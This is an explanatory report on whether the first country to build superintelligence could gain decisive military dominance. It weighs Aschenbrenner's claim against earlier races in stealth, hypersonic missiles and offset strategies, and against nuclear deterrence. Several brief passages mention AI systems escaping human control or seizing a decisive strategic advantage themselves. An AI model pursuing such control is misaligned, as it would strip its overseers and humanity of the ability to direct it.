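# Whether a lead in artificial intelligence could bring decisive military dominance, compared with earlier technology races

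## The claim that the first country to build superintelligence would dominate militarily

The United States and China are competing to lead in artificial intelligence (AI). Some analysts argue that the first country to build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best human minds, could defeat any other country's armed forces with little loss to itself. The best-known version of this argument is in *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI. Critics answer that leads in military technology tend to be short, that armed forces need years to turn an invention into equipment and trained units, and that a rival with a few surviving nuclear missiles can still retaliate.

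### Basic concepts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Narrow AI performs only specific tasks, such as recognising vehicles in satellite images. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that many people now expect AGI within a decade and that a few think it has already arrived.

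Superintelligence is hypothetical AI that would far exceed the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal writes that it could be three to five years away if models keep improving predictably with more data and computing power, but adds that it "is not a given".

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems doing AI research. Each generation of systems helps design a better one, which then does the next round of research faster. This could shrink the interval between AGI and superintelligence to months, leaving a rival that started slightly behind very little time to catch up.

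The other three concepts come from nuclear strategy. Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. A government that expects to win a war may still decide not to start it if it also expects to lose its own cities.

A country has second-strike capability if its nuclear forces can survive an attack and retaliate. Countries protect these forces by hiding them on submarines and mobile launchers, burying them in hardened silos, and building more than an attacker could hit.

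A disarming first strike is an attack meant to destroy or disable all of a rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them. Such a strike is very hard to pull off because it can't miss any of them, since a single surviving warhead can destroy a city. An attacker might therefore also use missile defences to shoot down whatever the rival still manages to launch.

### Aschenbrenner's version and its origin in Bostrom

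Aschenbrenner grants that a country can fall behind in stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles and still keep the military balance, because strength in other areas can make up for it. But he writes that those who have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". He thinks the world has not seen such a situation since nuclear weapons arrived.

Aschenbrenner argues that a country with superintelligence would have billions of automated scientists and engineers, each better than the best human, and would set many of them to work on weapons. He expects a century of military progress in less than a decade. Robots would meanwhile take over factory work, so the leader could also build millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. Within a few years, he argues, every military without superintelligence would be as outclassed as Iraq's was in 1991. He also thinks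 the leader could probably destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent before the rival could use it.

He says that a lead of one to three years could be decisive. That figure might come from simple arithmetic. If superintelligence fits a century of progress into ten years, each year of lead is worth about ten years of ordinary military progress. A lead of two or three years is then worth twenty or thirty, which is the gap he sees between the American-led coalition and Iraq. The result depends heavily on the speed-up. If superintelligence only doubled the normal pace, a three-year lead would be worth six years, and countries have lived with gaps of that size before.

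Aschenbrenner also suggests that a lead of "mere months" could be enough, but six months at the same pace would be worth only about five years of progress, so this claim needs a different mechanism. In a rapid intelligence explosion, a few months might separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI, and the first superhuman systems might be able to shut down a rival's forces by hacking before anyone had built a new arsenal. He calls this "plausible" and hedges it with a "perhaps". He is much more confident about a lead of a couple of years, but concedes that even then nobody knows the limits of science or the many frictions that could slow things down.

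The claim applies to whichever country builds superintelligence first, and Aschenbrenner does not assume that will be the United States. He thinks China could build power plants and data centres faster and could steal the algorithms it lacks.

The underlying idea appeared a decade earlier in *Superintelligence* (2014), where the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for an advantage large enough to let its holder dominate the world. He asked whether one AI project could get far enough ahead of the rest to gain such an advantage, and argued that this depended largely on how quickly AI went from human level to superintelligence. If the transition took days or weeks, the first project to begin it would probably finish before a second had started, but if it took decades, several projects would probably advance together. Bostrom's possible winners included companies,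 governments and the AI system itself. Aschenbrenner narrowed the question to rival states, set it in the near future, and described specific weapons.

### The claim in American policy

In November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner's essays appeared, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI, as The Washington Times (2024) reported. This was the first recommendation on the commission's list. Congress created the USCC in 2000 to report each year on the security implications of trade with China. According to MeriTalk, the commission meant by AGI systems at or above human level in all cognitive domains that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to superintelligence than to AGI as most people use the word. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told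 Axios (2025) that it was critical for the United States to be the "first mover".

The commission's later public priorities look different. In 2025 it led with a proposal for a single agency to run export controls and sanctions, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. Its warning about an irreversible first-mover advantage concerned quantum computing. A classified annex covered the race in advanced technologies, including AI, and may have included the AGI proposal. USCC's research paper *Two Loops* (March 2026) repeats the 2024 definition of AGI but describes a different risk, that Chinese manufacturers using freely available AI models across their factories could build up an advantage in industrial data without the most advanced chips.

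The newest edition, USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), came out on 18 November 2026 and has a chapter on China's attempt to control every layer of AI technology, from chips to finished models. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) summarises the AI recommendations. The commission wants independent security assessments before anyone uses Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters are free to download, in critical infrastructure or other sensitive settings. It also wants exporters of advanced AI chips to certify that their sales to China do not use up manufacturing capacity the United States needs. The summary does not list an AGI programme among the recommendations.

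On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down. The next day, Trump told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (ChinaTechNews.com, *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead*, 2026). He also argued that winning would itself help to deal with the risks of AI (AsiaOne, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). Aschenbrenner also connects a lead with safety, but he values it partly because the leader could use some of it to pause for safety work.

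Later that month Trump told an audience at the White House that the race would have a winner and a loser and no second place, according to MK.ru's *Назван исход гонки в ИИ по версии Трампа* (2026). On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force". *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members.

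These statements do not all endorse Aschenbrenner's claim. Republic World's *‘Goodbye AI, Hello Super Intelligence’* reports that Trump told the United Nations General Assembly he prefers the word "superintelligence" to "artificial intelligence", so when he talks about winning superintelligence he may mean leadership in today's AI industry. The remarks closest to the military claim were made at a White House roundtable on energy and are paraphrased in National Herald's *Donald Trump touts AI lead, hits China and Europe on energy*. Trump warned that dominance in AI would carry over to the battlefield, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that the leading nation in AI would become the preeminent military power. Preeminence is much weaker than the dominance Aschenbrenner describes, because a country can have the world's strongest armed forces and still be unable to disarm a nuclear rival.

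It is also unclear whether China is running the same race. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, examined Chinese policy in *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026). The report concludes that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley, and might never do so.

### The four premises

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call the position the "dominance doctrine" and lay it out in steps. AI systems take over AI research, which gives the leader a lead that feeds on itself. The leader then uses its AI to develop weapons that no one can match, and with these it can neutralise its opponents cheaply. Underneath lies an assumption that the people who build superintelligence can keep it under control. For comparison with earlier arms races it helps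 to separate the nuclear problem from the rest and to ask what rivals do in the meantime. That gives four premises:

1. The lead lasts or widens. If AI systems do the research, the side with the better systems improves faster, and a small lead at the start of an intelligence explosion becomes a large one. Theft is an obvious way for this to fail. Aschenbrenner himself expected American companies to lose their advantage to Chinese espionage unless they tightened security very soon.
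2. The leader turns the lead into fielded forces before rivals can answer. Designs have to become weapons in the hands of units that know how to use them, in numbers that matter. An attack by hacking alone would skip much of this work.
3. The advantage overcomes nuclear retaliation. The leader must be able to find and destroy, disable or intercept practically everything a rival could fire back.
4. Rivals do not prevent it, and the leader controls what it has built. A country that believes the first three premises has a strong reason to sabotage or attack the leader's programme before it succeeds. The leader, for its part, must be able to trust systems more intelligent than the people who give them orders.

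The full claim requires all four premises, so moderate doubts about each one compound. Someone who gave each premise a 70 percent chance, assuming that the earlier ones held, would have to give the whole claim about a 24 percent chance. The consequences also depend on which premise fails. If only the third fails, the leader still has overwhelming conventional and cyber forces but faces a rival whose nuclear deterrent is intact.

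The premises are also in tension. A faster intelligence explosion makes it easier to stay ahead and leaves rivals less time to respond, but it also gives the leader less time to check whether its own systems are safe. Aschenbrenner accepts this and thinks the leader might need to pause for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion. A country could do that without losing its lead if it were two years ahead, but not if it were two months ahead. A lead just long enough to win might therefore not leave enough time for safety checks.

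### Holders and doubters

Like Aschenbrenner, Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors hold this view. Their paper *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that if only one country had superintelligence, it might overpower the others much as Spain's conquistadors overpowered the Aztecs. Amodei has argued, more cautiously, that democracies may be able to turn a temporary lead in AI into a durable advantage.

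The doubters dispute different premises. The philosopher David Thorstad argues against the intelligence explosion, the main support for the first premise. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, points to how slowly new ideas move through procurement and production. CNAS holds that AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance", because a state would still have to apply it to valuable tasks at a reasonable cost. Someone could accept this claim about AGI and still agree with Aschenbrenner about superintelligence. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from an attacker with superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues take the prospect of a decisive advantage seriously, but warn that a race for it could provoke a war or end with humans losing control of the AI.

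Some people hold that last worry as their main position, which Amadori and colleagues call the "extinction doctrine". They largely agree with Aschenbrenner about how quickly AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but they expect superintelligence to escape human control, in which case no country would dominate the others.

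## What decisive dominance would mean

Writers use "dominance", "superiority" and "decisive advantage" for very different amounts of power. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes both Aschenbrenner and Amodei as examples of people who expect superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage. Aschenbrenner writes of complete dominance. Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority", which he hopes could lead to an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, but its thousands of nuclear warheads remained. The United States then had the strongest armed forces in the world but no safe way to attack Russia. If Amodei has that kind of superiority in mind, he is asking for much less than Aschenbrenner expects.

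### Control of the world

Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage is the most demanding of these ideas, because its holder could dominate the whole world. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a reading guide to the relevant chapter of his book, distinguishes having this advantage from using it. A holder that used it could create what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single agency powerful enough to solve all major global coordination problems. He thinks a superintelligent AI would be more likely to do this than a human group. One commenter on the guide links this to attitudes to risk, saying that a government would probably refuse even odds of world hegemony and its own destruction, but an AI that didn't mind risk might accept them.

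How much power decisive dominance takes depends on how much everyone else has. As the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes, a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. World domination may also require much more than the ability to threaten destruction, because the dominant power might have to be safe from every present and future attack. Russia, for example, can destroy American cities but does not dominate the United States.

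In a guest contribution to KatjaGrace's guide, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that an AI project with a billion-dollar budget would have to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world, and he thought that unlikely. Another reader objected that a project wouldn't need to outproduce everyone if it could get control of the main armies. Christiano's figure applies to a small project. The United States already produces about a quarter of the world's output, so it would need a far smaller multiple. This makes Aschenbrenner's claim about states easier to defend than the same claim about a single company.

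Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, use Bostrom's term more narrowly, for a military advantage large enough to take over the world. They oppose racing for this advantage and ask what it would consist of. They think it may be much safer to aim for one specific military capability than to build superintelligence and then look for the weapon.

### Advantage over a nuclear-armed state

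Katzke and Futerman use "decisive military advantage" to mean an advantage over states that lack superintelligence. They give two conditions for the first developer to gain it. Superintelligence would have to produce a very rapid or discontinuous leap in military capability, because rivals could match a gradual improvement with projects of their own. It would also have to undermine existing deterrents, above all the threat of nuclear retaliation. They give the United States' present advantage over China as an example of one that isn't decisive. The United States might eventually win an all-out war, but it isn't willing to risk losing a major city.

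The requirement about deterrents is part of what "decisive" means here, whereas the requirement of a sudden leap is a claim about how a country could reach that position before others caught up or interfered. A country that reached it slowly would be just as dominant, a possibility that Katzke and Futerman allow for but consider unlikely.

They also assume without argument that superintelligence would meet both conditions, in order to show that a race would be dangerous even if its advocates were right about what winning would bring. Their paper therefore helps clarify what the claim requires, but it isn't evidence that the claim is true.

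*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of military dominance by their effect on nuclear deterrence. A state with subnuclear dominance can project power widely and subdue its adversaries, but nuclear deterrence stays in place. The paper's examples of weapons that might provide this dominance include next-generation drones and a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. A state with a strategic monopoly can also upend the nuclear balance and decide its rivals' fate, for instance by locating their submarines and mobile launchers or by stopping the missiles they fire back.

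This is probably the most useful of the distinctions, but "subdue" is too strong a word for the lower tier. A state with subnuclear dominance could subdue a country that has no nuclear weapons, but against a nuclear power it would have to stop before its victim became desperate. A cyberattack that wrecked a nuclear power's electricity, water and communications all at once might provoke nuclear retaliation, which subnuclear dominance leaves possible.

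### Wonder weapons and systemic shifts

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, an American research organisation, distinguish two ways AGI could change the balance of power. Mitre (2025) presented the distinction to a Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon" that gives its first owner a large advantage. Or it might cause a systemic shift as many armed forces adopt it, changing whether hidden forces can avoid being found, or whether a few precise weapons can beat many cheap ones. In that case, Mitre expects the countries best able to adopt and manage the technology to gain the most, even if another country invented it.

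A wonder weapon wouldn't necessarily bring more complete dominance than a systemic shift. Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is a cyberattack so effective that the victim can't respond with one of its own. The victim's nuclear missiles might be unaffected. Such a weapon would be sudden, but it would give its owner only subnuclear dominance.

In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI has made progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. A century of normal progress would take about a decade, while the United States was still bringing its planned Columbia-class missile submarines into service. Those submarines rely on being hard to find. If they became easy to find, the country with the best sensors might come close to a strategic monopoly through gradual progress rather than a single invention.

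Pruet and colleagues add that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic change have often mattered more to the balance of power than particular weapons. One of their examples is the marine chronometer, a clock for finding longitude at sea. Its makers intended it for commercial navigation, but it also let European navies reach countries that had been safe from them. This suggests that an AI lead could be very important even without a wonder weapon. It gives less support to the idea that a lead of a year or two would be decisive, because rivals usually have time to respond to such changes.

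### North Korea

North Korea probably has a few dozen nuclear warheads, while the United States has several thousand. North Korea's economy is perhaps a thousandth the size of the American one, and much of its conventional equipment is decades old. If neither side used nuclear weapons, the United States and South Korea would very likely defeat the North Korean army, so the United States already has something close to subnuclear dominance over North Korea. Yet the United States has not invaded, and decades of sanctions and threats have not persuaded the North Korean government to give up its nuclear weapons.

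A weaker state can deter a stronger one without matching it, as long as it has a reasonable chance of destroying something the stronger state can't bear to lose. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that even a state with massive economic and conventional military advantages from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. If North Korea, which is far weaker than the United States, can deter a US invasion, China should find it much easier.

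The case isn't a clean test, though, because nobody invaded North Korea in the half-century between the Korean War armistice and its first nuclear test in 2006. During those years it had artillery within range of Seoul and an alliance with China. Both still help to protect it, so its nuclear weapons can't be the whole explanation.

North Korea's weapons protect its government, but they have not made the country rich or influential, or allowed it to conquer the South. A large country that fell equally far behind in AI might lose allies, markets and distant wars but remain safe from invasion.

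Someone who agrees with Aschenbrenner can accept all of this. He expects superintelligence to remove the nuclear deterrent, which the United States has never been able to do with confidence, even against North Korea. So the case shows how little control subnuclear dominance gives over a nuclear-armed country, but it doesn't rule out that someone could eventually remove such a country's deterrent.

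### Afghanistan and Iraq

Neither Afghanistan nor Iraq had nuclear weapons, and in both countries the opposing army collapsed quickly. The Taliban lost Kabul about five weeks after American bombing began in October 2001, and American forces took Baghdad in 2003 after three weeks of war. But the Taliban fought on for almost twenty years and retook Kabul in August 2021. The result in Iraq was more mixed. The United States removed Saddam Hussein, and Iraq still holds elections under a constitution written during the occupation, but the occupation also led to years of insurgency and civil war.

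Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that a lack of military power was not why the United States failed to impose the governments it wanted. He doubts that AGI would solve the problem, because no message, however well written, would persuade people to act against their core interests. People who suspected that AGI was writing the messages might distrust even honest ones and resist more strongly. He adds that nuclear powers have often struggled against countries without nuclear weapons, so even a reliable nuclear monopoly might not let a country win everyday disputes.

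However, American forces in Afghanistan needed a good deal of local cooperation because they were trying to build a government that could survive without them. An occupier willing to rule by force indefinitely would need less, and might use robots where the United States relied on soldiers. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI surveillance might enable an "unshakable totalitarian regime". A government that could build one at home might be able to do so in a conquered country. No occupier has had such tools, so we can't tell from Afghanistan and Iraq whether they would work.

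These wars are also weak evidence against narrower claims. A country that wanted only to destroy its rival's missiles and air force would not have to govern the rival's population. Destroying them would be a military victory even if the rival later rebuilt them.

### What different arguments require

Some common arguments about AI need only a small part of what Aschenbrenner describes, while others need more than he defends in detail.

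| Degree of advantage | What the leader could do | What the rival would still have | Argument that needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superiority in one region | Win a limited war there | Forces elsewhere and nuclear weapons | AI could decide a war over Taiwan |
| Subnuclear dominance | Defeat the rival's conventional and cyber forces | A working nuclear deterrent | The leader in AI would have the world's strongest armed forces |
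| Decisive military dominance | Defeat all the rival's forces at an acceptable cost | Too little retaliation to deter an attack | A lead in superintelligence could let one great power disarm another |
| Decisive strategic advantage | Control the world and keep that control | No way to challenge the leader, then or later | The first country to build superintelligence could decide the future |

A war over Taiwan would depend largely on who controlled the sea and air around the island. The United States could sink an invasion fleet without being able to find a single Chinese mobile missile launcher, and China could take the island without being able to disarm the United States. Mitre's cyber weapon would matter here, and he warns that it could upset the military balance in "key theaters". China would have to land an army and keep it supplied, while the defenders would only have to prevent that.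 Weisiger expects advanced AI to make well-supplied defensive positions even harder to attack, so an AI lead might help the United States more in such a war than the same lead would help China.

Controlling the world requires much more than disarming one rival. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, so any one of them would have to overcome or win over the other eight. It would then have to stop all of them from rebuilding their arsenals or developing superintelligence, perhaps for decades. The difficulties of occupation matter much more for this goal than for a single disarming attack.

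Both sides can mistake evidence about one row of the table for evidence about another. The comparison with Iraq in 1991 supports the idea that a technological lead can bring subnuclear dominance, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the comparison can't show that the country leading in AI could disarm China. Critics make the opposite mistake if they use the failure in Afghanistan to argue that superintelligence could not defeat a rival's armed forces.

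### The standard for comparison

The fairest standard for judging Aschenbrenner's claim is decisive military dominance over a nuclear-armed peer, meaning the ability to defeat all of a comparable power's forces, including its nuclear forces, with losses the attacker would accept. Dominance below the nuclear level would be too weak a standard, since even without superintelligence the United States already has it, or nearly has it, over many countries. Permanent world control would be too strict, because a country could disarm its main rival and still fail to control everyone else.

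The words "at a cost the attacker would accept" leave some room for judgement. A government that feared an imminent attack might accept a risk of losing a city that it would refuse in peacetime. It would also need good reason to believe beforehand that its own attack would work. A cautious leader would value an untested system that might stop every missile much less than one that almost certainly would.

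Subnuclear dominance is still worth judging separately for each earlier race or war. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and subnuclear dominance could be enough to win almost any conventional war against them. Nuclear-armed powers also fight over interests they wouldn't risk their own destruction to protect, and a country with subnuclear dominance could expect to win many of those conflicts.

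## Why a lag in stealth or hypersonic weapons can be offset, and why AI might differ

Armed forces rarely lead in every technology, and a country that falls behind in one can often compensate, which strategists call an offset. The country might develop countermeasures against its rival's weapon or do the same job with a different weapon. It might also build more of its older equipment, change its tactics to give the rival fewer targets, or get help from allies. Aschenbrenner thinks offsets can work against a lead in stealth or hypersonic missiles but would fail against superintelligence, because it would put the leader ahead in every other technology as well.

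### The American offset strategies

The term "offset" comes from American planning against the Soviet Union, whose army in Europe was much larger than the forces facing it. In the 1950s President Eisenhower decided not to match that army. Instead, his "New Look" policy relied on America's far larger nuclear arsenal and the threat to use it if the Soviet army invaded. The Diplomat's *A Tale of Two Offset Strategies* (2014) credits American nuclear superiority with allowing Eisenhower to cut the defence budget by 40 percent between fiscal years 1952 and 1956, although the end of the Korean War in 1953 would have brought spending down anyway. This superiority began to fade in the 1960s. Threatening nuclear war over an invasion of West Germany became less credible once the Soviet Union could destroy American cities in return.

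By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union and its allies outnumbered NATO in Europe by about three to one. Defense Secretary Harold Brown and his research chief, William Perry, invested in precision-guided weapons, stealth aircraft and better sensors. One of their programmes, Assault Breaker, was a plan to stop Soviet tanks before they reached the front and, according to War on the Rocks' *The Cold War Offset Strategy*, "rip the heart" out of a Soviet attack. Soviet commanders intended to attack in waves, with the second and third pouring through any gap the first made. Airborne radar would find these later waves far behind the front, and missiles would scatter guided munitions over them.

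Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Second Offset* notes that the benefits of stealth and precision weapons took most of 20 years to arrive. War on the Rocks describes an American task force at the end of the Cold War that expected potential adversaries to have both technologies soon.

In both periods the United States had better technology and fewer soldiers. A country that fell behind in AI would need to compensate for worse technology rather than fewer soldiers, so these strategies are only a partial model for it. The Soviet Union is probably a better model, because it made up for weaker electronics with more tanks and, later, a nuclear arsenal as large as the American one.

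### Stealth

A radar sends out radio waves and picks up the echo from an aircraft. The surfaces of a stealth aircraft deflect most of the waves away from the radar, and its coatings absorb some of the rest. Engineers express the strength of the echo as a radar cross-section. The echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, because the signal spreads out on its way to the aircraft and again on its way back. The range R at which a radar can detect an aircraft therefore depends on the fourth root of the radar cross-section σ:

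R ∝ σ^(1/4)

Reducing an aircraft's radar cross-section to a ten-thousandth of its original value cuts the detection range to a tenth. If a radar can detect an ordinary bomber 400 kilometres away, it detects the stealthy version at 40 kilometres. At 900 kilometres an hour, that reduces the warning time from about 27 minutes to less than three.

The United States had a long lead in stealth aircraft. Its first stealth attack aircraft, the F-117, entered service in 1983, and China's first stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service only in 2017. Secret science doesn't explain the gap, because the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev openly published much of the theory for calculating radar echoes in 1962, and American engineers used it to design an aircraft.

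On 27 March 1999, during NATO's bombing of Serbia, a Serbian unit shot down an F-117 with a missile system the Soviet Union had introduced in the early 1960s. By most accounts, the crew first picked up the aircraft on an old low-frequency radar. They then switched on their more precise guidance radar for only seconds at a time, so that NATO had little chance to find and attack it. NATO had made their job easier by flying similar routes night after night.

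Low-frequency radar can detect stealth aircraft because their shape reduces the echo most when radar waves are much shorter than the wings and tail. Waves one or two metres long are closer to the size of those parts and produce a stronger echo. But an antenna of a given size produces a wider beam at longer wavelengths, so the radar shows only roughly where the aircraft is and usually can't guide a missile to it. The Serbian crew that shot down an F-117 in 1999 made up for this with good tactics.

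Serbia shot down one F-117 but was still defeated. NATO lost only two crewed aircraft to enemy fire in 78 days of bombing, and Serbian forces left Kosovo in June. A large power has more ways to counter stealth, such as placing receivers in several locations to catch the radar waves that a stealth aircraft deflects, or using infrared sensors to detect its heat.

A country that lags in stealth can also attack the support that stealth aircraft depend on. An F-35 stealth fighter can fight only about 1,100 kilometres from its base without refuelling, and the American base on Guam is more than 2,500 kilometres from Taiwan. The bases in Japan are closer, but many Chinese missiles can reach them. China could therefore do a lot of damage to an American stealth fleet by attacking airfields and tanker aircraft, without detecting a stealth fighter in the air.

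### Hypersonic weapons

Hypersonic weapons fly at more than five times the speed of sound. Long-range ballistic missiles have done that since the 1950s, but their warheads follow a predictable arc, whereas hypersonic weapons can manoeuvre, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains. A hypersonic glide vehicle separates from its rocket and can then change course, so defenders who detect the launch still can't tell where it is going. Hypersonic cruise missiles can also manoeuvre, but they use an air-breathing engine for most of the flight. *Hypersonic Weapons* (Sayler, 2024) adds that ground-based radar detects these weapons late, partly because they fly low, and that the defender may have time for only one attempt to intercept.

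Russia and China fielded hypersonic weapons before the United States. Russia announced in December 2019 that it had activated two missiles carrying Avangard, a nuclear-armed glide vehicle. China has deployed the DF-17, a missile with a range of up to 2,000 kilometres that can carry a glide vehicle. The US Army planned to have its first battery of Dark Eagle hypersonic missiles in 2023. Lieutenant General Frank Lozano, who is responsible for the programme, now says the battery is "fully fielded", according to Forces News' *Much-delayed Dark Eagle hypersonic long-range missile ready to go, says US General*. Bloomberg had reported in October 2026 that it was not, and Lozano did not directly call that report inaccurate, according to UA.News' *US Army says first Dark Eagle hypersonic battery is ready*.

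The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the American government for Congress, reviewed the American programmes in mid-2026. The table draws on GAO's *Navy Ship Modernization* (2026), DefenseScoop's article *GAO* about the agency's wider annual review, and later news. It also uses the Congressional Research Service's information on Russia and China.

| Weapon | Country | State of the programme |
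|---|---|---|
| Avangard | Russia | In service since 2019, probably in small numbers |
| Kinzhal and Zircon | Russia | In use against Ukraine |
| DF-17 | China | In service |
| YJ-21 | China | Version for launch from bombers developed |
| Dark Eagle | United States (Army) | First battery fielded, by the general's account; second due in early 2027 |
| Conventional Prompt Strike | United States (Navy) | First test from a destroyer planned for 2027; on submarines in the early 2030s |
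| ARRW | United States (Air Force) | Purchases began in fiscal year 2026 |
| HACM | United States (Air Force) | Still a prototype; planned test flights cut from seven to five |

The Army and Navy use the same missile, which costs about $67 million. The factory can build six or seven a year, but it needs to reach 12 to stabilise production. One Dark Eagle battery holds eight missiles, so at the present rate the factory takes more than a year to build enough to fill one battery.

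This lag does not seem to have hurt the United States much. Russia and China could already hit American cities and bases with ballistic missiles. Russia built Avangard to get past American missile defences, but the United States relies on nuclear deterrence to protect itself from Russia's long-range missiles. It also has other ways to attack distant targets, including stealth bombers and submarines with cruise missiles. A Tomahawk cruise missile costs roughly $2 million, so the United States could buy about 30 for the price of one hypersonic missile. Tomahawks are much slower and easier to shoot down, but that many could overwhelm some defences.

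The comparison also overstates how far behind the United States is. American glide vehicles carry conventional warheads, so they must land much closer to their targets than nuclear ones, which makes them harder to build. Still, China's hypersonic weapons could force American ships to stay further from Taiwan. Thomas Modly, then acting Secretary of the Navy, seems to have exaggerated when he said in 2020 that hypersonic weapons could "pose an existential threat" to the United States.

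### Intercepting missiles over Ukraine

Russia advertised the Kinzhal as a missile that no air defence could stop. On 4 May 2023 a Ukrainian crew shot one down over Kyiv with a Patriot, an American air-defence system. In Modern War Institute's *Hypersonic Hype*, the air defence officer Peter Mitchell explains that the Kinzhal is a poor example of a hypersonic weapon because its rocket motor burns out early, and it then coasts, loses speed to air resistance and can't turn sharply. Ukraine's air force claimed to have shot down 40 Kinzhals in the first three years of the war, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine downs almost 100 ballistic missiles, 40 Kinzhals since invasion*.

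Most of these missiles still get through. *Iskander*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, counts 939 Kinzhals and related Iskander ballistic missiles fired up to 24 October 2025, of which Ukraine intercepted 227, or 24 percent. Ukraine intercepted none in 273 of the 345 attacks, sometimes because no Patriot was nearby, and stopped all or most of the missiles in 18.

Russia has adapted too. Its crews may now be firing the Iskander on a steeper path so that it arrives faster. The force with which a missile can turn grows with the square of its speed, so doubling the speed would quadruple that force. Better decoys could also explain the falling interception rate. RUSI expects Patriot's makers to respond, and Russia to then adapt again.

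Countermeasures are also only useful in sufficient numbers. Ukraine's interception rate for ballistic missiles fell to 17 percent in April 2026, from an average of 37 percent in the first quarter, probably because the Iran conflict had used up many Patriot missiles, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung. Three Zircons fired that January all got through, as Kyiv Post found in air force records. In July, Russia fired 41 missiles in one night, including 25 ballistic missiles and ten Zircons. Ukraine stopped 18 of the 41, according to Polishchuk (2026), in *Why do Russian strikes on Kyiv become harder to intercept?*

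Ukraine has no missiles comparable to Russia's and not enough defences against them, but Patriots from its allies and plenty of soldiers and drones of its own have been enough to prevent defeat. Ukraine still suffers, because many missiles hit their targets. Its experience is weaker evidence about China's glide vehicles, which probably manoeuvre much better than a Kinzhal and which nobody has yet fired in a war.

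### AI as a source of weapons

Stealth makes an aircraft harder to detect, but it doesn't help anyone design a better submarine. Superintelligent systems would be able to invent weapons, and the same systems could work on submarines, sensors, missile defence and hacking at once. If the leader improved quickly in all of these areas, most kinds of offset would become harder. The leader could defeat a rival's countermeasures soon after they appeared, and the rival would not be ahead in any other technology. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article by Hendrycks and his co-authors, similarly suggests that the first country to automate AI research could gain an expanding lead in both offence and defence.

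AI might also prevent a rival from offsetting its lag by building more missiles. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* starts from an estimate that each dollar spent on missiles forces the defender to spend ten on stopping them. If AI automated most of the design and production work, the leader might make interceptors for $100,000 each while its rival's missiles still cost $1 million. The leader could then afford to outbuild the rival. But at the estimated ratio, stopping a $1 million missile costs $10 million, so that cost would have to fall a hundredfold.

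Microelectronics is a partial precedent for a lead in AI. In the 1970s and 1980s the American lead in computing improved guided weapons, sensors and the design of stealth aircraft at the same time. This worried Soviet commanders, and in 1984 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, then chief of the General Staff, warned that new conventional weapons were becoming almost as destructive as nuclear ones. Yet the Soviet Union still had its nuclear arsenal and a huge army, and the United States could not have defeated it without unacceptable losses. The precedent shows that one lead can spread to several kinds of weapon, but we can't infer from it how far an AI lead would spread, because computers only helped human engineers, while superintelligence could replace them.

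A rival could also choose where to compete. Suppose the leader has four times as much research capacity and divides it equally among ten fields. If the rival puts all its capacity into one field, such as hiding its missile launchers, it will do two and a half times as much research there as the leader. This helps if the leader just has more researchers of the same quality, but much less if the leader's AI can solve problems that the rival's AI can't solve at all, as Aschenbrenner expects.

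### What a research lead leaves out

A lead in research doesn't give a country factories or power plants. According to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, China installs 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots and adds more electricity capacity each year than all other countries combined. If the United States built superintelligence first, China might still be able to build ordinary weapons faster for some time. The United States would have much less to compensate with if China led in both AI and manufacturing.

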